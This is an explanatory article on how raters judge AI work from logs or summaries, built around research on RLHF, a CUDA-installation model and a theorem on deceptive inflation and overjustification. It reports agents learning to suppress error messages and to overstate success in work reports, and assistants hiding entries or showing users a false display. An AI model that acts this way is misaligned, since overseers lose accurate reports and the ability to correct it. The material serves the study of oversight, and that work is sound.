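# Estimating the quality of AI outputs from partial or summarised views

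## What a rater sees and what the rater must infer

People who judge an AI system's work seldom see all of it. For example, a developer might decide whether to accept the work of a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands on its own, from the agent's final report. Much of AI training relies on similar judgments, in which someone judges the whole from a part or a summary.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a simulated robot had to grasp a ball. People compared video clips of its attempts, and training steered the robot towards the behaviour they preferred. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. As Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the evaluators sometimes believed that the hand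 held the ball when it was only in front of it, so they gave the wrong behaviour a good mark even though they wanted the right one. The researchers at OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

### The working vocabulary

An output is whatever an AI system produced or did, including the steps that led to the result. Its trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions behind it, which for the robot was the hand's movement in three dimensions. A rater is a person or model that scores or compares outputs, and a judge is a language model acting as a rater. The view is the part or summary of the output that the rater receives, which here was a flat video clip. True quality, written G, is how good the rater would consider the output, by the rater's own values, if the rater knew everything relevant. A rater who does not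 know everything relevant forms a belief about what happened, and perceived quality, written G_obs, is the quality the rater expects given that belief. When the hand hovered in front of the ball, G was low and G_obs was high.

The clips served a training method that now goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Their system has a policy, the learned rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and this policy produces trajectories. A rater compares pairs of short clips from them. A reward model, which is a second neural network, learns from these comparisons to give each clip a score r, such that

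P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either of two outputs with equal scores, and almost certain to choose the higher-scoring one when the difference is large. It learns these scores from choices that raters make after looking at the view. The policy then learns to raise the score, so the raters' choices also shape behaviour that no rater has looked at.

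Contractors watched clips lasting one to two seconds and typically answered in three to five. According to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the human operator had to review only about 0.1% of what the agent did. The standard robotics tasks also penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, which a person watching a video cannot see directly. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty in advance because they did not expect human preferences to reflect it, although the strain on the joints would still matter on a physical robot.

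### Coarse views

A view is coarse when different outputs can produce it. The robot's clip was coarse because a grasp and a well-placed hovering hand looked much the same in it. A rater's best estimate from such a view is the average true quality of all the outputs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability.

Researchers can measure how much a view leaves out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 4,799 questions from the records of coding agents working on 37 programming tasks, then gave the questions to the same language model while varying what it could read. The model scored 52.0% with only the agents' accumulated reports, 73.6% with everything that had appeared in the terminal, and 92.7% with the full record. In one task, the agent had noticed that for certain kinds of user account, changing a password and then connecting from another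 device could crash the page instead of logging the user out. Its progress reports did not convey this.

Even in 30 tasks where the final repair passed hidden tests, the reports trailed the full record by 34.8 points. Xu and colleagues kept only questions that the full record could answer at least in part, so the figures measure what the reports lose, which a supervisor may not need. To check this, they had two language models mark which questions in a sample were relevant to supervision. The gap was 36.1 points on the questions that both models marked as relevant.

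A rater can allow for missing information if they know how often the view they see comes from each kind of output, so missing information does not by itself make an estimate wrong.

### One hundred runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times and the rater sees only the report at the end of each run. A good run counts as 1 and a bad run as 0. At first the agent's reports mention most of its failures. Later its policy changes so that the agent does the work exactly as before but suppresses the error messages.

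| | Original policy | Policy that suppresses errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good run, clean report | 80 | 80 |
| Bad run, clean report | 5 | 20 |
| Bad run, error report | 15 | 0 |
| Good runs among clean reports | 80 of 85 (94%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Estimate for a clean report by a rater who has not noticed | 94% | 94% |

Under the original policy, 94% is a calibrated estimate because it equals the average true quality of the outputs that produce a clean report. Under the new policy, the same figure is 14 points too high. Average perceived quality has risen from 80% to 94%, although no additional runs have succeeded. Training against perceived quality can therefore favour such a change. The installation log in the next section is a detailed example.

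A rater who keeps count would notice that the error reports have stopped, but they would also have stopped if the agent had learned to avoid those 15 failures. There would then be 95 good runs and, again, 100 clean reports.

In the example, a bad run can produce a clean report, but only bad runs produce error reports. Real agents show a similar pattern, though the numbers are small. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were reports of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%).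 An agent can do a job properly and still misdescribe it, so this is not the share of bad runs. But of 339 claims in the study that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated success.

### Right on average, unable to rank

Under the original policy the calibrated rater gives 94% to 85 runs and 0% to the other 15. The average of these estimates is 0.85 × (80/85) + 0.15 × 0 = 0.80, which is exactly the true share of good runs. The agreement follows from the law of total expectation, by which the average of the conditional averages equals the overall average:

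E[ E[G | view] ] = E[G].

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove the corresponding result for RLHF. They write J for the average true quality of a policy's outputs and J_obs for the average perceived quality, and they show that the two are equal if the rater knows the policy and reasons correctly about the environment. Let P(t) be the probability that the policy produces trajectory t, and P(v) the probability that the rater receives view v. After seeing v, a rater who applies Bayes' rule believes in t with probability P(t | v). Averaging over views gives

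J_obs = Σ_v P(v) Σ_t P(t | v) G(t).

The product P(v) P(t | v) is the probability that t and v occur together. Summing it over all views leaves P(t), and so

J_obs = Σ_t P(t) G(t) = J.

The derivation requires the rater's belief to come from the same policy that produced the runs, but it doesn't require a good view. Lang and colleagues remark that a rater who observed nothing could still give correct feedback on a policy by working out its expected performance directly. For the rater who missed the change, the frequency of clean reports comes from the new policy (1.00), while the belief about those reports comes from the old one (0.94). The terms no longer cancel, and the result is 0.94 when the true value is 0.80.

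To meet this condition, the rater would have to know the complete policy, how the environment responds to each action and how views arise from states. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. They also describe a rater who knows less, and who starts with a prior over possible policies and revises it with each observation. That rater is right on average across the policies in the prior, but may be wrong about the particular policy under review. For their main results, they assume even less and allow the rater's belief to be any probability distribution over trajectories.

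Even where the condition holds, a rater who is right on average can be wrong about individual runs. The rater gives the same 94% to all 85 runs with clean reports, including the five bad ones, and can only guess which of two such runs is better. The same limit applies to classifiers. *Beyond calibration* (2022) defines a calibrated score as the average of the true probabilities over all cases that receive it, and gives an example of a calibrated classifier whose score differs from the true probability in every case. This error, which remains even when the scores are calibrated, is called grouping loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that a predictor can ignore part of its input and remain well calibrated, because it averages over the inputs it does not distinguish.

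The variance of true quality across the 100 runs is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under the original policy, differences between the reports account for about 0.113 of this variance, or 71%. Under the policy that suppresses errors, they account for none of it. A rater who notices the change and corrects the estimate to 80% is calibrated again but cannot tell the runs apart.

The rater could not solve this problem by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions, a, b and c, of which c is the best. Action c usually leads to a state that looks to the rater just like the result of b, but occasionally it leads to the same state as a, which looks different. If the rater prefers the appearance that b and c share, training settles on b, which produces it every time. If the rater prefers the other appearance, training settles on a. No pattern of preferences between the two appearances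 leads training to c.

### Three sources of error

A rater's estimate can be wrong because the view is too coarse, the rater's belief is mistaken, or the policy has changed since the rater formed that belief. Distinguishing these causes matters because a fix for one may not help with another.

A coarse view limits even a rater who reasons perfectly, and the remedy is to show the rater more. The white lines in the robot's scene were an easy way to do this. More material is not always enough, though. In the measurements of Xu and colleagues, reading the whole terminal output closed only about half of the gap between the reports and the full record.

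A rater with a mistaken belief assigns the wrong probabilities to the outputs that could have produced a view. In the robot hand example, raters made this error and also had a coarse view. If they had thought hovering as likely as grasping, they would have rated the clip lower, though they still could not have said which of the two it showed. A rater who sees the whole output can still make this error. Lang and Forré distinguish being unable to see a trajectory from being unable to evaluate it, and give the example of an attempted mathematical proof that a person can read in full without being competent to say whether it is correct. Such a reader can still give a calibrated estimate if they know how often proofs of this kind are correct, but is mistaken if they are more certain than that record warrants.

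A rater's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the short road, and a car that learns from this preference but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In their human study, priming people to think differently about an agent's capabilities changed the preferences they gave. This belief is about what the agent will do later, whereas the raters of the robot hand were wrong about what it had already done. Dandekar and colleagues also give an upper bound on the trained policy's loss in performance, based on the mismatch between the rater's belief and an ideal one.

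An estimate that was once sound can become wrong when the policy changes, whether a person or a reward model made it. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model never received feedback on the agent's later behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same events. Leike and colleagues explain that such a reward model must estimate rewards for situations it has had no feedback on, and can overestimate them.

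Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue during training. This works in Pong, because anyone who watches a new clip can see the pointless volley. It would not help the rater of the 100 runs, because the new policy's reports look exactly like the old policy's clean reports, and another round of ratings would again give 94%. Someone has to inspect the runs themselves. A check of 50 runs with clean reports would find about three bad ones under the original policy and about ten under the policy that suppresses errors.

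## An installation log that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues use a model small enough to calculate by hand to study how partial views affect training. In the model, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card on a user's computer, and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such cards. The rater sees only the log that the installation commands print. CUDA never installs without the drivers, and installs with probability p when they are present.

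Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop or try to install CUDA. With default logging, the log shows either a success message or an error. If the agent adds "2>/dev/null" to the end of the command, which discards error messages, the log still shows a successful installation, but a failed one produces the same log as stopping after the drivers.

Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and successfully installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and suppressing the error subtracts a further r points because the user may object to hidden errors. The true quality G of a run is the sum of these rewards.

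### What the rater believes about a silent log

The rater in this model knows that the log is incomplete and cares about what really happened on the computer. Lang and colleagues record the rater's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each view and a column for each trajectory. The entry B(t | v) is the probability that the rater assigns to trajectory t after seeing view v, so every row adds up to 1. These are the rows for runs that start with the drivers:

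| Log after the driver message | Agent stopped | Failed, error suppressed | Failed, error logged | Succeeded, default logging | Succeeded, errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about CUDA | 1 − p_hide | p_hide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success message | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 1 − w |
| *True quality G* | *1* | *−4 − r* | *−4* | *11* | *11* |

The number p_hide is the rater's probability that a log with nothing about CUDA conceals a failure. The rater also can't tell which command produced a success message, but both kinds of success are worth 11, so the value of w makes no difference. The full matrix has two more rows for runs that skip the drivers.

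Multiplying B by the true qualities gives the quality that the rater expects from each view:

(B·G)(v) = Σ_t B(t | v) G(t).

This comes to 11 for a success message and −4 for an error message. For a log that is silent about CUDA it comes to

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r).

When the rater compares two views, v and v′, the probability of choosing v is

P(v preferred to v′) = σ(β[(B·G)(v) − (B·G)(v′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

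This has the same form as the rule Christiano and colleagues use for reward models, with expected quality in place of the score. The constant β sets how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher expected quality. For example, if r = 1, p_hide = 0.5 and β = 1, the silent log has an expected quality of −2 and the error message has −4, so the rater prefers the silent log with probability σ(2), or about 88%.

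### Why ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen the complete trajectories. In the example, it therefore attributes the 88% preference to a true quality difference of 2. But a failure with a suppressed error is worth −5, one point less than a failure with a logged error.

The function σ is invertible, so anyone who knows the exact choice probabilities can calculate the difference in score between any two options. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model recovers all these differences, and therefore every score up to a shared constant. The differences come from the rater's expectations about views, however. If each trajectory t always produces the same view O(t), the reward model learns

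G_obs(t) = (B·G)(O(t)),

plus a constant. An agent that stopped and an agent that concealed a failure get the same score, since their logs are the same.

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score. Apart from the constant, this is the average perceived quality,

J_obs(π) = Σ_t P_π(t) G_obs(t),

where P_π(t) is the probability that policy π produces trajectory t. The constant doesn't change which policy comes first, so the policy that ordinary RLHF ranks highest is the one that maximises J_obs, not the average true quality J. Lang and colleagues note that the same argument covers direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

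### How much suspicion prevents the trick

Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, so p = 0.5, and keep r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5. The three options after the drivers then have these averages:

| Option | True average J | Perceived average J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install with default logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Default logging is best for the user, but training selects the command that suppresses errors.

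The two installation commands look the same when they succeed. They differ only when the installation fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. In that case one leaves a silent log and the other an error message, so the difference in J_obs between them is

(1 − p) × [1 − p_hide(5 + r) − (−4)] = (1 − p) × [5 − p_hide(5 + r)].

This is positive whenever p_hide < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks that four out of five silent logs conceal a failure would still train the agent to conceal failures, because an error message confirms a failure and a silent log might not be hiding one. If the user objected more strongly to hidden errors, with r = 20, a rater who put p_hide above 20% would not train the agent to hide them.

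The threshold does not depend on the success rate p. As long as some installations fail, all that matters is whether the rater thinks worse of a silent log than of an error message. But the true loss from hiding errors is (1 − p)r, so the user loses little when CUDA usually installs successfully.

### Overestimation, underestimation and the theorem

To describe this kind of failure in general, Lang and colleagues split the rater's error on each trajectory into two quantities:

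- overestimation error: E⁺(t) = max(0, G_obs(t) − G(t))
- underestimation error: E⁻(t) = max(0, G(t) − G_obs(t))

With the numbers above, a failure with a suppressed error is worth −5, but the rater expects −2, an overestimate of 3. An agent that stopped has earned 1 point, but the rater also expects −2, an underestimate of 3. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimate and underestimate over the runs of a policy π. For the policy that suppresses errors, Ē⁺ is 1.5 because half its runs fail.

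A policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. Lang and colleagues base the term on a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Neither definition requires intent, and in the model the agent follows the policy with the highest score.

A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. Correcting an underestimate is normally useful, and becomes a fault only when it does more harm than good. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser about the past week's work. The adviser gets a fuller picture, but the student could have explained the work in 15 minutes and used the rest of the hour to plan next steps.

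Their Theorem 4.5 states that these are the only two ways for ordinary RLHF to go wrong in this setting, provided that each state determines its observation. If a policy π* maximises J but not J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single trajectory. At most one of E⁺ and E⁻ can be above zero, so E⁺(t) − E⁻(t) = G_obs(t) − G(t). Averaging over the trajectories of any policy π gives

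Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Writing this equation for π_obs, subtracting the same equation for π*, and rearranging, we get

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)].

Both brackets on the right are positive, because π_obs scores higher than π* on J_obs and lower on J. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive. If overestimation has risen, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If underestimation has fallen, π_obs shows overjustification, because J has also fallen.

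The equation also gives the size of the change. In the CUDA example, switching from default logging to suppressed errors raises J_obs by 1 and lowers J by 0.5. Overestimation increases by the total, 1.5.

Overestimation alone does not show that training chose badly. Lang and colleagues construct a case with four outcomes, from *a* (best) to *d* (worst). The rater cannot tell *a* from *b*. Trying for *a* usually ends in *d*, so the best policy is to go for *b*. The rater overestimates *b* because it might have been *a*, but training still selects the right policy. In another of their examples, training selects an option that the rater underestimates and avoids a better one because it looks the same as a disastrous one.

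### When stopping is the right decision

If p is below 1/3, an attempt to install CUDA costs more on average than it brings in, and the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. This policy always leaves a silent log. Take p = 0.1 and r = 1, with a very suspicious rater whose p_hide is 0.9:

| Option | True average J | Perceived average J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with default logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
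| Install with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Suspicion makes the error-suppressing command less attractive, but it also makes stopping look terrible. Training therefore selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because an error message at least shows that the agent hid nothing. This is overjustification, because the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the user loses 3.5 points.

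A more trusting rater would not solve the problem. The J_obs of suppressing errors exceeds that of stopping by p × [10 + p_hide(5 + r)], which is positive for every level of suspicion as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. An agent that suppresses errors gets a success message if the installation works and the same silent log as an agent that stops if it fails, so it never looks worse to the rater. Ordinary RLHF therefore cannot arrive at the best policy when p is between 0 and 1/3.

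Training can reward an agent for hiding a problem it didn't cause. Lang and colleagues describe an environment in which a run starts by chance in a good or a bad state, and the first observation looks the same to the rater either way. From the bad state, the agent can go to the good one and collect its reward, or go straight to the end. The detour is better for the user, but it reveals where the run began. If the bad state is bad enough, training produces an agent that goes straight to the end, which hides the bad start from the rater.

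### Paying to show a success

In the other installation task, the agent has to install the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Default logging records only errors, so the log looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or stops after Python. The agent can also add the flag "--verbose", which prints a long account of the installation. The rater would rather not see this account, so a success with verbose logging is worth r points less than one with default logging.

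Let p_default be the probability, in the rater's mind, that a log with nothing about NumPy comes from a quiet success. The formulas that Lang and colleagues give correspond to a reward of 5 for a quiet success, 5 − r for a verbose one and −1 for a failure. Counting from the point where Python is in place, the averages are:

| Option | True average J | Perceived average J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 5p_default |
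| Install with default logging | 6p − 1 | 5p × p_default − (1 − p) |
| Install with verbose logging | p(6 − r) − 1 | p(6 − r) − 1 |

For the user, default logging is the best choice whenever p is above 1/6. In J_obs it always comes behind stopping unless the installation is certain to succeed. A quiet success looks no different from stopping, and a failure produces an error message that stopping would have avoided. Training therefore chooses between stopping and verbose logging. They are equally good in J_obs when

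p_default = [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, this threshold is 0.3. If p_default is 0.1, stopping has a J_obs of 0.5, default logging −0.25 and verbose logging 1.5. Training selects verbose logging, whose true average is 1.5, although the best available average is 2. The user loses half a point on average in exchange for evidence they didn't want, which is overjustification.

If p_default is 0.9, stopping has a J_obs of 4.5, higher than either kind of installation. The agent never installs NumPy, but the rater assumes that it usually has. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 4.5, although the agent has removed nothing from the log, which would have been silent anyway.

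Their definitions also classify this case as overjustification, because the average underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0 and J falls from 2 to 0. That is a poor fit with the everyday meaning of the word, since the agent has justified nothing. The error fell because there are no quiet successes left for the rater to underestimate. The theorem accounts for the errors correctly, but its two labels do not always describe what the agent did.

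No belief about silent logs leads ordinary RLHF to default logging here. More trust in silent logs makes the agent stop, and more suspicion makes it print too much. In the CUDA task with p above 1/3, by contrast, enough suspicion produces the best policy.

### Simulations and limits

Lang and colleagues tested the thresholds by simulating the whole procedure with a synthetic rater whose choices followed the formula above. The reward model was a list with one number for each state, and they gave it the exact choice probabilities for pairs of trajectories. They then used value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best policy for a given set of rewards, to determine what the agent would do. For these tests they fixed p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the rater's belief.

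In the CUDA task, the switch from suppressing errors to default logging matched the predicted threshold in every case. The NumPy task had four mismatches, and in each one training selected verbose logging when the formula predicted the agent would stop. Apart from those four cases, the results confirm that ordinary RLHF finds the J_obs-best policy in a very small environment. They are not evidence about how people read logs, because no person rated anything.

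The model also depends on several simplifications, including that each trajectory produces a single view. If the same trajectory could produce different views, the reward model would learn from a mixture of choice probabilities, which does not generally correspond to the difference between two average scores. Deriving G_obs from the rater's choices would then no longer be exact.

The synthetic rater also calculates an expected value over complete histories of the computer. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that people in complex environments instead form beliefs about a few relevant features. They regard their choice rule as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model. Later experiments with human raters test what people do when they can't check an answer.

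For simplicity, the example also assumes that the rater's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Once the agent in the CUDA task has learned to suppress errors, it never stops early, so every silent log comes from a failure. A rater who discovered this by inspecting some runs would raise p_hide to 1. Training on new comparisons from that rater would return the agent to default logging when p is above 1/3. When p is lower, updating the belief does not help, because at every value of p_hide, suppressing errors has a higher J_obs than stopping. A training method could instead account for the rater's beliefs when interpreting the comparisons, as the next section discusses.

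Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. This excludes agents that tell the rater directly how the work went. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. Coding agents' written reports are closer to this case than to an installation log.

### Hiding information for the user's benefit

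Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an agent can remove information from a log without working against the user. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn it. In the version they study, each may also see only part of the environment. The assistant's reward depends on how things turn out for the human, whereas the agent in the installation log was rewarded for how things looked.

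This difference can reverse the assistant's behaviour. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does better not to run it, which is worth 0. With logging on, the human can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which raises the expected value to 0.5, so the best assistant switches logging on even though this reveals its failures.

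Emmons and colleagues define when an assistant reduces what the human sees by comparing how informative different signals are. One signal is at most as informative as another if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing the state of the world. The conversion may include random steps, but the same procedure has to work for every state. The first signal is strictly less informative if the reverse conversion is impossible. For example, a log without its error messages is strictly less informative than the complete log, because someone could delete the messages but couldn't reliably restore them.

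An action is observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same immediate reward and the same effect on the world but gave the human a strictly more informative signal. The definition requires equal effects, so it excludes cases where the assistant shows less because showing more would have disrupted the work.

In ordinary decision theory, a person who decides alone and reasons correctly can never lose by receiving free information. Emmons and colleagues prove a related result for a helpful assistant that knows nothing the human doesn't. There is always a best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant never interferes with the human's observations. They also identify three situations in which an assistant has a reason to interfere.

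A user asks an assistant to list which of the ten existing versions of CUDA are available. Only some of the available versions work with the other software on the machine. The user can't see which ones do. The assistant can, but it can't tell the user and can only remove entries from the list. Installing a compatible version is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. Every best pair of policies for the user and the assistant in this game requires the assistant to hide entries.

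Whether the user loses information in this example depends on what they know about the assistant. A user who thinks that entries might disappear for any reason learns less from a shorter list, while one who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from it than from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference in this broader sense. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. The rater of the installation log, however, did not know the policy.

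**The assistant needs to learn what the human wants.** A user has to choose between two computers in a cluster. They care a great deal whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little which company made the ordinary processor. Both machines have ordinary processors, so an accurate display would lead the user to choose by manufacturer. The assistant can make one machine appear to have graphics processors, so that the user's choice reveals which type they prefer. In the numerical version of the example, the present choice is worth at most 1, but a later decision the assistant makes for the user is worth 10.

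This is harder to defend than the filtered list, because the user now believes something false about the machine. It counts as interference even when one considers the assistant's whole policy. The assistant still shares the user's goals, so even a false display is not proof of bad intent, though the user could reasonably object to it.

**The human makes mistakes.** A user must choose between two options for a command. The better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the other is worth 0. The full manual gives the exact values. A short summary identifies only the better option, so its reader expects that option to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose less reliably when the difference in value is small, following the same kind of rule as the rater of the log. With β = 1, a reader of the summary picks the better option about 98% of the time. A reader of the manual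 does so 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1. On average, the user gets a value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

The advantage is small and depends on the choice rule. The manual gives the better result at low β, and both results approach 4 as β becomes very large. The example shows that an assistant could have a reason to leave things out even when it knows nothing that the human doesn't, but it does not establish that real readers do better with summaries.

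In theory, communication removes the first two reasons. If the assistant in the CUDA example could tell the user which versions are compatible, it could leave the list unchanged. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has an unlimited channel to the human, there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere with observations. When the assistant also has to learn the human's preferences, their result requires channels in both directions. The user could then state a preference between types of processor, and the assistant would not need to disguise a machine. Neither result covers a human who makes mistakes.

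In practice, messages take time to write and read, and either side may misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues therefore expect interference to remain relevant even for assistants that can send text. Constant questions would also burden a user whose assistant makes many decisions.

Their simulation shows when hiding information helps and when it hurts. A human chooses one of five products, each of which has one attribute that the human sees and another that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products but can't describe them. When the assistant had no private information, each extra product it hid made the result worse on average. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also discards what the human knew about it. When the human chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide four of the five products and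 so make the choice for them.

These results concern ideal assistants that share the human's goals, so they are not evidence that present systems hide things for good reasons. A rater who notices that a log is missing entries can't tell from the gap alone whether the agent filtered out clutter or concealed a failure. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose any interference and let users override it. In the CUDA example, the assistant could add a line to the shortened list with the number of versions it removed and a command to show them.

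## What the log leaves undecided when the rater's beliefs are known

Ordinary RLHF fails in the installation tasks because it treats a judgement of the log as a judgement of the complete run. A learner, the algorithm that infers the rater's values from comparisons, could avoid this mistake if it were given the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider a very favourable case, in which the learner is given the whole belief matrix B, the log the rater saw each time, a measure of how consistently the rater chooses, and unlimited comparisons. Even then, it can't always work out the true quality of every trajectory.

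### When the rater sees the complete run

When the rater sees each trajectory in full, the choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine, up to an additive constant, the quality function G, which assigns each trajectory its true quality. Lang and colleagues take this result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Ordinary RLHF applies the same calculation to logs, but here it recovers the true scores. The unknown constant again makes no difference to which policy is best.

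Some other facts stay hidden without doing harm. If one step always follows another, moving a point of reward from the later step to the earlier one leaves every total unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a similar case for random rewards. Comparisons of expected totals can't distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean, but most uses of the learned reward depend only on the mean. A partial view can, however, hide facts that affect which policy is best.

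### One log with two explanations

Suppose an agent has to remind a customer about an invoice. The log shows whether a reminder went out, but not whether the agent sent it once or twice. When the log shows a reminder, the rater assigns probability 0.8 to one and 0.2 to two. One reminder is worth 5 points, two are worth 10, and a run without a reminder is worth 0. The rater therefore expects a run whose log shows a reminder to be worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, and the learner can infer this value from the rater's comparisons with runs without a reminder.

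The learner knows the two probabilities and has to find the value x of one reminder and the value y of two, such that

0.8x + 0.2y = 6.

The true values (5, 10) fit, but so do (6, 6) and (8, −2). In the last pair, a second reminder does harm. More comparisons would not help, because a rater with any of these values would make the same choices. The solutions differ by multiples of (1, −4), which leave the rater's expectation unchanged because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. The **kernel** of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes in quality that leave the expected quality of every view unchanged.

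Now suppose the learner also knows that each reminder adds the same amount. Then y = 2x, the equation becomes 1.2x = 6, and the only solution is x = 5. This extra knowledge is a restriction on how quality is built up. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the quality of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, and a matrix Γ turns a list of state rewards into a quality for every trajectory. The **image** of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of all quality functions that Γ can produce. Here the image contains only multiples of (1, 2) and the kernel contains only multiples of (1, −4), so the only change in both is zero.

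The restriction has to be true, though. If the customer resents a second reminder and the true values are (8, −2), the rater still expects 6 and the learner still concludes (5, 10), with nothing in the feedback to reveal the mistake.

### The theorem

Lang and colleagues call a quality function **feedback-compatible** if a rater who held it would choose between every pair of views with the same probabilities as the real rater. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a quality function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

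G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ and c a constant.

The intersection ker B ∩ im Γ is the **ambiguity**. It contains every change to G that leaves the rater's expectations the same and that state rewards could produce. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to a constant, as it does under full observation.

The proof starts with a function G̃ that gives the same choice probabilities as G. Since σ is invertible, both functions give the same difference in expected quality between any two views, so B·G̃ and B·G differ by one constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so adding c to every trajectory adds c to every view. It follows that

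B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0,

which puts G̃ − G − c in the kernel. It is also in the image, because G and G̃ are sums of state rewards, and so is a constant if one spreads it over the steps of runs of equal length. Conversely, adding an element of the ambiguity changes no expectation, and adding a constant changes all of them equally, so the choices stay the same.

The ambiguity remains even with more data or better measurement of the rater's preferences. In a reply to a reader of a blog post on the paper, Lang agreed that a learner who already knew the rater's exact score for every view would "still be doomed".

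If each trajectory always produces the same view and some trajectories share a view, B has more columns than rows, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. The learner can then rule out wrong answers only through the image. In a one-step task, the image rules out nothing because each outcome can have any reward, so any two outcomes that look the same leave an ambiguity. In longer tasks the image can help, but Lang cautions in the blog post that some ambiguity will usually remain.

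Random errors in a view can be less of a problem than missing distinctions. Lang and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, worth −1 and 2, where the rater sees the correct label two thirds of the time. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the rater expects a value of 0 after one label and 1 after the other. A learner who knows B can calculate the true difference of 3 from this difference of 1. The learner could not do this if the rater saw the same label for both outcomes.

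### Why the CUDA log stays ambiguous

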